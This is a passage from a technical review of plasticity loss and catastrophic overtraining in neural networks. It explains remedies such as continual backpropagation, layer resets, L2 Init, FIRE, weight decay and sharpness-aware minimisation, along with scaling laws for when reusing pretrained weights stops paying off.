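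### Extrapolating to frontier models

The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say this is consistent with another team's results on the effects of longer pre-training, but that team measured performance after fine-tuning.

For much larger models, the prediction depends on which weights one counts. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. Counting all the weights puts the onset at roughly 560 trillion tokens, while counting only those used for each token puts it at about 32 trillion. Moonshot trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens, so it could be far from the onset or close to it.

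Neither estimate is reliable. The full model is about 3,300 times as large as the largest one tested, and over that range a difference of 0.1 in the exponent changes the prediction by more than a factor of two. The experiment also kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, unlike most pre-training runs, which lower it at the end.

Even if a frontier model has trained long enough to start losing its ability to learn, the loss may be too small to matter. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and differences between languages often obscured it. Their percentages are also relative to each model's own first cycle, so a worse score does not mean that a fresh network would have learned Vietnamese better.

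### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation to keep a network learning without discarding what it knows. It adds one operation to ordinary training, which is to replace the least useful units from time to time. After each step, the algorithm updates a score for every unit:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

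A unit with a low score has little influence on the next layer. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not initially affect the network's output. Because the new unit's score is also zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of steps while it learns.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, continual backpropagation replaced only a fraction 0.00001 of the eligible units in each layer per step, or about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. This was enough to eliminate the gap between the continued network and those trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation also performed best on the long series of ImageNet tasks. In the walking robot experiment, the method also needed a small penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended too much on the exact settings.

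In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) obtained poor overall results with continual backpropagation and two similar methods when they trained image networks on growing datasets. Lee and colleagues had also found that such methods brought only limited gains in accuracy on unseen images. Continual backpropagation may therefore work better when inactive units are the main problem than when a network has learned features that generalise poorly.

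### Resetting layers and keeping the data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experiences in a way that damages later learning. To produce an extreme case, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and then updated it 100,000 times on those alone. The agent never recovered, even after normal training on almost a million new data points.

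An agent that behaves badly also collects worse data, which could explain the failure without any loss of plasticity. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its data to a fresh agent with the same settings. The fresh agent learned quickly, so the data were good enough, but the old network could not learn from them.

Their remedy is to periodically reset the last few layers to random weights, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the store of past experience. The table gives the average score over the middle half of the results for three learning algorithms. The Atari scores are on a different scale from the robot scores.

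| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Performance falls after a reset, but in these experiments it usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. Deleting that experience as well was highly damaging. *AltNet* (2025) notes that resetting a whole network causes sharp drops in performance, which would be a problem for a robot already in use. The timing of resets may matter too. In two simulated robot tasks with noisy observations, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss was greatest very early in training and that later resets caused smaller drops in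 performance.

A company with its own training data can use the same approach, though it will need to do some retraining. This is not an option for someone who has downloaded only a model's weights, because resetting its layers would remove knowledge that they have no data to restore.

### Pulling weights towards their starting values

A gentler alternative is to pull the weights back a little at every step. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes L2 Init, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

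new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (w − w₀)²

Here w is a weight's current value, w₀ is its value before any training, and λ sets the strength of the pull. If the ordinary loss no longer depends on a weight, the penalty alone moves it back to w₀. The usual penalty on large weights pulls them towards zero instead. Random starting values vary between units, so returning weights to those values also keeps the units different. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with L2 Init lost significantly less plasticity than those trained with the usual penalty.

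L2 Init could remove the wrong suitcase charge that ordinary training left in the taxi example. If the charge had started at 0 before the old run, L2 Init would halve it in about 350 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01. But w₀ must be the value from before the old run, and someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its original random weights. If they use the inherited weights as w₀, the penalty helps preserve the wrong charge.

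Han and colleagues' method, FIRE, needs no record of the starting weights. It replaces each weight matrix W once, between rounds of training, with

W′ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

FIRE replaces a weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. No direction dominates the new matrix, so the next round of training is better conditioned. On two of three image datasets, FIRE did better than every other method tested after a warm start, and L2 Init learned more slowly.

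Resetting part of a network before ordinary fine-tuning can also help. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that selectively resetting weights in pre-trained image models improved accuracy and learning speed on several networks and datasets. But the resets hardly changed how fast a vision transformer learned, and they made one network worse at classifying brain tumours.

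### Tests on language models

Han and colleagues also tested FIRE on a GPT model with about 100 million weights. They pre-trained it on Wikipedia text, then continued training on a mixture of that text and a broader web collection. Resetting all the weights gave worse results than keeping them, even though the old weights had lost some plasticity. Shrink-and-perturb did better than keeping the weights unchanged, and FIRE did better still. They note that the model was small and that they still had the old data.

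They compared continual backpropagation and L2 Init only on image tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested continual backpropagation as a possible remedy for language models but did not test this. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024), an earlier paper, gives some reason for caution. It found that resetting units was not enough for a tiny language model trained on altered Shakespeare text, but penalizing large weights kept the model's weights and attention stable.

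*Forget Forgetting* (2025) combines selective resets with weight averaging. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, its tests included language models with more than a billion weights but covered only eight tasks. In their own experiment, the 314-million-weight model began to lose plasticity only after 118 tasks, so eight may be too few to tell whether the method prevents the loss.

Other studies look for plasticity loss in post-training. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the primacy-bias experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The model was trained 200 times on one small batch of preference data before it received the rest, and its mathematics scores never caught up with those of a normally trained model. The paper's remedy is to reuse each batch several times, but first move the weights partway back to their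 values at the start of post-training. Together with changes to the data and the loss, this improved several preference-training methods. Because the weights move back toward the inherited model rather than toward random values, the method is not a way to remove errors that model already had.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a milder intervention. When long reinforcement learning stalled or suddenly made a language model worse, the researchers kept the model's weights but reset the optimizer's averages and replaced the reference model, an earlier copy that the model is trained to stay close to. This restored stable progress, so a model that stops improving has not necessarily lost plasticity in its weights.

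Too much supervised fine-tuning can also make a model hard to improve by reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes. The scores on a mathematics test were similar, at 15.2 and 15.8, but the longer training made the model far more confident. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after the shorter training. Reinforcement learning then improved it less. Its gradients were larger than the other model's, but its weights moved less, perhaps because successive gradients pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

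Liu, Liu and colleagues restored much of an over-trained model's ability to improve by averaging its weights with the base model's, then resetting the units most responsible for its excessive confidence to their base values. This worked on mathematics and agent tasks. But averaging equally with the base model also halves every change fine-tuning made, so it might bring back an inherited error that fine-tuning had corrected.

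## Why longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune

Pre-training a model for too long can make it harder to fine-tune, much as fine-tuning it for too long can make it harder to improve by reinforcement learning. Developers usually judge a base model by how well it predicts text, and assume that a better base model will also be better after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where this assumption failed. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with about a billion weights, using whichever learning rate worked best for each checkpoint. The fine-tuning data was Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach a model to be helpful and harmless.

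The base model kept improving throughout its pre-training on 3 trillion tokens, but the fine-tuned models did not improve with it. The model fine-tuned from the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the model fine-tuned from the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as a model fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion tokens, half as much pre-training.

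Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for the point beyond which more pre-training makes a model worse after later modification, even though the base model has improved. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and it also appeared with a second instruction dataset. When they taught the model to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving those answers but lowered the model's scores on some language tests.

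The effect was not found in a model with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, the larger model would need around 17 trillion tokens to reach it.

The OLMo-1B result also has a confound, which Springer and colleagues point out. All the checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones had both seen more tokens and trained at lower learning rates. Either difference could explain why they fine-tuned badly.

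### Sensitivity that grows with training

To remove the confound, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They did a separate run for each amount of text and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each one, so the final learning rate was the same for every model.

They began with the simplest possible modification, which was to add random noise to the weights:

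new weights = old weights + γ × noise

Here γ sets the amount of noise. Springer and colleagues then measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise worsened these predictions more in models that had trained for longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

A model's loss after the noise is its loss before the noise plus the damage the noise does. Suppose that two successive doublings of pre-training lower the base model's loss from 3.00 to 2.90 and then to 2.85, while the damage from the noise grows from 0.04 to 0.08 and then to 0.16. The loss with noise is then 3.04, 2.98 and 3.01, so it falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve. If the noise did half as much damage, the loss would be 3.02, 2.94 and 2.93, and would still be falling. In the experiments, too, the loss began to rise later in pre-training when there was less noise.

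Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly, but it produced the same pattern. With the fine-tuning rate held fixed, models that had pre-trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text, and the decline began earlier at high rates.

Developers adjust the fine-tuning learning rate to suit the model. If heavily trained models work best with smaller steps, this adjustment could make up for their greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues therefore chose the rate that gave the best results on each of six new tasks. Even so, as pre-training grew longer, the fine-tuned models eventually got worse at predicting web text for four of the tasks, and at the new task itself for two, including one of those four. Only a question-answering task showed neither problem. A rate below the best one could delay the loss of old abilities, but the model then learned the new task less well.

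*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers some independent support. It tested whether a tiny disturbance early in fine-tuning leads to a loss barrier between the disturbed model and an undisturbed one. By this measure, longer pre-training made small image networks more stable, but it did not consistently stabilize versions of BERT, and it could make language models with billions of weights less stable.

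### Why it happens in a linear network

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining occurs in a two-layer linear network. Such a network, if it starts from small weights, learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the squared error. But noise in the weights can disturb a feature only once the network has learned it, so each new feature also makes the network more sensitive. When the network learns one more feature, the expected loss with noise changes by at least

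(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the number of inputs and γ is again the amount of noise. Suppose that 2dγ² is 1 and the features have strengths of 4, 2 and 0.5. Learning the strongest feature can lower the loss by as much as 12, and learning the next can lower it by 2. Learning the weakest raises the loss by at least 0.25, because the added sensitivity costs more than the feature is worth.

The argument for fine-tuning is similar. In this network, fine-tuning leaves a feature at zero if pre-training never learned it. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength 1 and the new task needs it at strength 3. If pre-training stopped before learning the feature, its absence adds 1² = 1 to the error on the old task, both before and after fine-tuning. If pre-training continued until the network learned the feature, it adds nothing to that error before fine-tuning but (3 − 1)² = 4 afterwards, because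 fine-tuning raises its strength from 1 to 3.

This happens only if the new task differs enough from the old one. In the example, the new task must need the feature at more than twice its old strength. Springer and colleagues also proved that a penalty for moving away from the old weights delays the damage but worsens performance on the new task.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The small controlled models all ended at the same learning rate, so the final rate cannot explain why the longer-trained ones were more sensitive. But the rate decayed during every run, and the longer runs spent more steps at low rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay makes models fragile by increasing their sharpness.

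Sharpness matters because it determines how much a given change in the weights costs. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation for small changes:

rise in loss on old data ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

In the taxi example, the curvature is 5, so moving the weight from its best value of 3 to 3.2 raises the loss by ½ × 0.04 × 5 = 0.1. If the curvature were 50, the same move would raise the loss by 1.

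The learning rate, λ, limits how sharp a region the weights can settle in. Gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature is above 2/λ, because each step then lands farther from the lowest point than it started. With a curvature of 5, the learning rate can be at most 0.4, which is why a rate of 0.5 made the error grow in the taxi example. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/λ, and then stays close to it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, so the weights can move into a much sharper region. This account fits plain gradient descent best. Large language models train on small random samples with optimizers such as AdamW, and no one has proved that they follow the same rule.

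Rofin and colleagues looked for the pattern in five language models with public checkpoints. They estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run and lowered it at the end. Their sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall.

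Forgetting followed the same pattern in SmolLM3. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints at a fixed, high learning rate, those from the decay phase suddenly lost much more of their general ability. The number of training tokens had been growing all along, so it cannot explain the jump by itself. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also does not rule out an effect of longer training, since a model that spends more time at low learning rates may become even sharper.

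### Large steps in fine-tuning

A low learning rate at the end of pre-training seems to increase later forgetting, but a low rate during fine-tuning reduces it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, on Anthropic-HH conversations at a range of constant learning rates. When they compared the models at the same training loss, those fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

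The models trained at higher rates had also changed more inside. To measure this feature drift, Rofin and colleagues found the k directions in which a layer's activity varied most, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average angle between the two sets:

drift = (1/k) × Σ arccos(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 when the old and new directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Higher rates produced larger angles at the same training loss.

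They explain this by noting that, within a single training step, the angle grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose a full step would lower the loss from 1 to 0, while half a step would lower it to 0.25. The half step achieves three quarters of the improvement with half the change in angle. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss as a few large ones while changing the model's features less.

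Starting from a sharper model had the same effect as raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues recommend using the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that does not harm performance on the new task. But they compared models by training loss, so their results do not show how much a low rate might reduce performance on unseen conversations.

The recommendation also has a drawback for a developer worried about inherited errors. A low rate would tend to preserve faulty features along with useful ones, as it mostly did with the planted box in Lubana and colleagues' experiments. None of the overtraining studies tracked whether a fragile model loses its old errors along with its old skills.

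### Two meanings of "harder to fine-tune"

Most of the evidence suggests that an overtrained model can usually learn new data, but its weights are so sensitive that learning damages what it knew before. Researchers sometimes describe overtraining as a loss of plasticity, but a network that has lost plasticity over many tasks has a different problem, which is that it improves too little on new data. Rofin and colleagues even describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they pick up new features and lose old ones more readily.

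A single test score may not distinguish the two faults. A model can fail a test of instruction following because it never learned to answer in the right form or because it forgot the facts, so researchers need to measure its loss on the new data and on the old data separately. Springer and colleagues did this in their small models. After they tuned the learning rate, declines on the old data were more common than declines on the new task, but both occurred.

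Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula predicts when a model of a given size will start to lose plasticity. OLMo-1B began to fine-tune badly not long after the point predicted for its size. But the damage seems to have been largely forgetting rather than lost plasticity, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The remedy depends on which problem the model has. Replacing inactive units may help a network that has stopped learning, but a model that changes too readily needs smaller weight updates, or pre-training that leaves its weights in a flatter region of the loss landscape.

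### Pre-training without decay

If learning-rate decay makes a model fragile, leaving it out should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They kept the learning rate at its maximum of 0.0003 until the end of pre-training for some models, and for others lowered it to a tenth of that or to zero, using three decay schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each.

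The researchers repeated the comparison with a mid-training stage, and again with 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, about a hundred times the usual recommendation for a model with a billion weights. The table compares the models whose learning rate never fell with the best result from any schedule with decay. A higher loss is worse, and the scores are averages over several tests.

| Training before fine-tuning | Weights | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
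|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Pre-training | 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Pre-training and mid-training | 1 billion | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Pre-training and mid-training | 8 billion | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 1 billion | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | 1 billion | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

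In every row, the model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better after it. An advantage of 0.3 points would mean little on its own, but the pattern held across six settings, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Lowering the learning rate only in mid-training did not avoid the problem. For the model with 8 billion weights, this gave the best scores before fine-tuning, 2.1 points above the model with no decay, but after fine-tuning it was 2.5 points behind that model. Developers whose base model has already gone through decay could still benefit from holding the rate steady in mid-training. With 8 billion weights and a late decay in pre-training, this gave a score 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning than lowering the rate further.

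Models trained with decay ended in regions about two to three times as sharp as those trained without it. Among the billion-weight models, the correlation between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning was −0.709, so sharpness accounted for about half of the variation in a small sample. Yano and colleagues averaged tests of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, so the overall scores do not show whether the models without decay learned more or forgot less. Small fine-tuning steps may also let the weights settle, which would make up for some of what the base model lost by skipping decay.

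### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay, unlike learning-rate decay, acts on the weights themselves:

new weight = old weight × (1 − learning rate × weight decay) + ordinary update

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained models with different weight decay values and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, general language tests and safety. They define plasticity as performance on the new task after fine-tuning. The usual weight decay is 0.1. The table shows which of the values they tried gave the lowest loss in the base model and which gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

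| Model design and number of weights | Pre-training tokens per weight | Best for the base model | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

They tried only three values for the largest model and four for the longest-trained one, so the best settings for those models are rough estimates. The general result held when they varied the learning rate in pre-training, or the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

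Among the models pre-trained on 140 tokens per weight, the two with stronger weight decay had higher loss before fine-tuning but did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks afterward. The loss was 2.6088 with a decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 also lowered the base model's average on five general tests from 61% to 56%, while raising it to 0.3 lowered the average by only one point.

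The length of the run may explain why the best weight decay was lower with more training. At the OLMo 2 models' peak learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that gets no other updates halves in about 17,000 steps with a decay of 0.1, and in about 1,700 steps with a decay of 1.0. The shorter run lasted only about 14,000 steps, so the usual decay of 0.1 had little time to shrink the weights. The longer run lasted about 100,000 steps.

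Han and colleagues offer three possible reasons why stronger decay helps. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could identify the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal activity. Part of the attention mechanism used fewer independent directions, about half as many with a decay of 1.0. The models also fitted their particular training text less closely. All three changes accompanied the improvement, but Han and colleagues did not show that any of them caused it.

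It is unclear whether stronger weight decay reduces forgetting. The models that did best on the new tasks sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning, although many still scored higher on the general tests afterward because they had started higher.

### Training for flatness

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting directly, with an optimizer that penalises sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose surroundings also have a low loss:

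minimise, over the weights θ, the highest loss at any point within distance ρ of θ

Each step of SAM first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as much computation.

One study compared SAM with AdamW in models with 20 to 150 million weights, fine-tuning each model at many learning rates. In one test, two 60-million-weight models, one trained with SAM and one with AdamW, were pre-trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. When both had reached the same loss on code, loss on web text had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, or 80% less forgetting with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pre-training.

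SAM usually gave a similar or slightly worse base model, so it may have only slowed training down, making the SAM models less fragile because they had learned less. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing base models with equal losses, and the SAM models still forgot less. Curvature measurements supported their explanation, since the SAM models were flatter in the direction fine-tuning moved them.

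Two changes to ordinary pre-training that take less compute also reduced forgetting. One was a higher peak learning rate, which helped even where it made the base model worse. The other was a shorter decay phase. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

SAM can also make an existing model less fragile. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM for a mid-training stage of 50 billion more. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version had an average score of 42.9, compared with 43.2 for a version with standard mid-training. When both were fine-tuned to the same loss on the new data, the SAM version forgot 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with a set of general instructions. It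 showed no improvement with a dataset about music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why.

The SAM model also lost 40% less performance when its weights were compressed to 4 bits each. Compression doesn't train a model on anything new, so this damage cannot come from a conflict between old and new tasks. The damage matters in practice because developers often compress the models they inherit.

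Someone who has only a finished, sharp model can still change how it is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this on OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pre-training. The first moves gradually from the pre-training loss to the loss on the instruction data, instead of switching at once. The second mixes in a fixed share of pre-training text throughout fine-tuning. Both methods kept strong performance on the new task and reduced the damage from overtraining, so the damage depends partly on how training moves from the old task to the new one. Both require some text like the original pre-training data.

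### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Nobody has shown whether catastrophic overtraining affects frontier models. The tests of learning-rate decay used models with up to 8 billion weights, and the tests of weight decay used models with up to 4 billion. If the risk depends on the number of tokens per weight, small models trained for a long time would be the most exposed. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per weight. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. Kimi K2.5 trained on about 30 trillion, or about 29 per weight (about 940 counting only the weights it uses on a given token). But if learning-rate decay is the main cause, a large model could become fragile at a much lower ratio.

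Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, also leave open whether stronger weight decay would help models that are much larger or that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning. Even if it did, a developer might prefer weaker decay for its lower pre-training loss.

Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and used each method to train its intermediate checkpoints on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to a model's original answers. But the longest-trained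 checkpoint had seen only about 50 tokens per weight, so no checkpoint was overtrained in the way OLMo-1B was.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that more pre-training helped. They took 14 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights, after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They lowered the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, which avoids the confound in the OLMo-1B result. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with longer pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and solved more mathematics problems afterwards. The longest run reached 200 tokens per weight, less than a tenth of the level at which OLMo-1B declined, and the tests covered only mathematics.

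Reinforcement learning also usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, so an overtrained model may already have lost some of its skills before reinforcement learning begins. To find out whether reinforcement learning restores them, researchers would need to take checkpoints from well past the point in pre-training where fine-tuning starts to do harm, put each through both stages, and test old and new abilities after each stage.

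## When to reuse old weights and when to train from scratch

Whether old weights are worth reusing depends largely on how much training the old model has had and how much the new one will get. One way to measure their value is by how much extra data a model trained from scratch would need to do equally well. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), using language models learning to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had already trained on ordinary text.

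One of the pre-trained models had 40 million weights and saw only 300,000 characters of Python. A fresh model of the same size needed roughly a thousand times as much Python to match it. Hernandez and colleagues call this extra amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

data transferred = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning dataset and N is the number of weights. Increasing the Python data tenfold raises the data transferred by only about 50%, so pre-training matters less as the fine-tuning dataset grows.

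Models with about a million weights performed better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The pre-trained models did not catch up even with ten or a hundred times the data that brings a fresh model close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification because the pre-trained weights seem to adapt poorly to new data. However, they used training settings chosen for models that learn text from scratch and tried few others. Better settings might have removed the disadvantage, and larger models might not have had it.

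*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added the amount of pre-training to the calculation:

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pre-training data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and A, G, E, α and β are constants. G is the "transfer gap", which remains however long pre-training lasts. In this formula, more pre-training always lowers the final loss, so it cannot describe ossification.

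### A scaling law for reuse

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, looked for a formula that could help decide when to reuse old weights. They did more than 450 training runs on models with between 15 million and 1 billion weights. Each model first trained on web text. Some then switched to computer code or mathematics, which is called continual pre-training. Others were enlarged and trained further on the same web text, which is called model growth.

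Liew and Kato enlarged models in two ways. Stacking doubles a model's depth by placing a copy of its layers on top of the originals. Width expansion duplicates units within each layer and scales down their outgoing weights, so the larger model initially gives the same outputs as the smaller one.

The final loss fitted this formula:

L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × log D1) + E

- L is the loss after both stages, measured on unseen text of the second-stage kind.
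- D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages.
- E is the part of the loss that more training data cannot remove, and A sets the scale of the rest.
- D1^(−α1) is the head start from the first stage. It shrinks as D1 grows, which lowers the loss.
- D2^(−α2) is the ordinary benefit of second-stage training.
- α3 × log D1 weakens that benefit. The longer the first stage, the less each doubling of the second stage achieves.

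This formula differs from its rivals in its last term. Liew and Kato tested each formula by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the others. For a model with 0.1 billion weights doubled by stacking, the typical error was 0.0028 with the term and 0.0078 without it. The formula with a transfer gap did about as badly as the one without the term. For continual pre-training on code, the errors were 0.0016 with the term and 0.0021 without it, so the weakening was harder to see.

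Learning-rate decay does not explain all of this. When Liew and Kato started the second stage from a checkpoint saved before the decay, α3 stayed at 0.004 for code and fell from 0.017 to 0.009 for stacking. Models with longer first stages had larger gradients in the second stage, which may mean their weights were in a steeper region. But the size of the weights showed no clear trend, and direct measurements of sharpness showed only a rough trend.

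### Where more pre-training stops helping

The formula implies that a longer first stage can eventually make the final model worse. To find out when, subtract E from both sides and take natural logarithms:

log(L − E) = log A − α1 × log D1 − α2 × log D2 + α3 × log D1 × log D2

Two of the terms on the right contain D1, and together they equal

(α3 × log D2 − α1) × log D1

While the bracket is negative, raising D1 lowers the loss. The bracket is zero when log D2 = α1/α3, so the crossover comes at

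D2 = e^(α1/α3)

With exactly that many second-stage tokens, the length of the first stage makes no difference. With more, extra first-stage training raises the final loss.

Liew and Kato fitted α1 = 0.106 and α3 = 0.004 for the model with 0.1 billion weights trained further on code. The ratio α1/α3 is 26.5, and e^26.5 is about 320 billion tokens. The table shows what the formula predicts if the first stage is ten times as long.

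| Second-stage tokens | Change in the reducible loss (L − E) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | −5.2% |
| 10 billion | −3.1% |
| 100 billion | −1.1% |
| 1 trillion | +1.0% |

The crossover point is very uncertain. An α3 printed as 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which puts the crossover anywhere between 17 billion and 14 trillion tokens. Liew and Kato's fit for the same model with 25% replay gives about 17 billion tokens, and the fit for mathematics gives around 10^25 tokens, far more text than exists. The standard runs for this model used only about 9 billion tokens, so even the lowest estimate is outside the range of the main experiments.

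Liew and Kato looked for the crossover directly by doubling a 15-million-weight model and training it for much longer than usual. After 9.2 billion second-stage tokens, the loss was 3.070 for the version with 0.29 billion first-stage tokens and 3.074 for the version with 9.2 billion, the order one would expect beyond the crossover. After 27.7 billion second-stage tokens, however, the order had reversed, with losses of 3.056 and 3.054, and the estimated error had grown to 0.006.

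Models grown from 0.5 to 1 billion weights did not cross over either. A base trained on 74 billion tokens led one trained on 9 billion by 0.0083 after 148 billion second-stage tokens, and by 0.0043 after 258 billion. The curves were converging, as the formula predicts, but Liew and Kato found no clear evidence of what happens after they meet.

One experiment compared a model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch, to models grown to that size from 0.5 billion. The grown models did better in short runs, whatever the length of their first stage, but the fresh model did better in longer runs. The comparison counted only second-stage tokens, so the grown models fell behind despite their additional first-stage training.

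### Whether the old model is already paid for

A developer who downloads a model pays only for the second stage, while one who trains both models pays for everything. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Growing a model from N weights to 2N therefore costs

6 × N × D1 + 12 × N × D2

and training a model of the larger size from scratch on D tokens costs 12 × N × D. The costs are equal when D = D2 + D1/2. Suppose the base model trained on 74 billion tokens and the grown model on another 148 billion. If the developer paid for both stages, the fair comparison is with a fresh model trained on 185 billion tokens. If the base model was free, it is with one trained on 148 billion.

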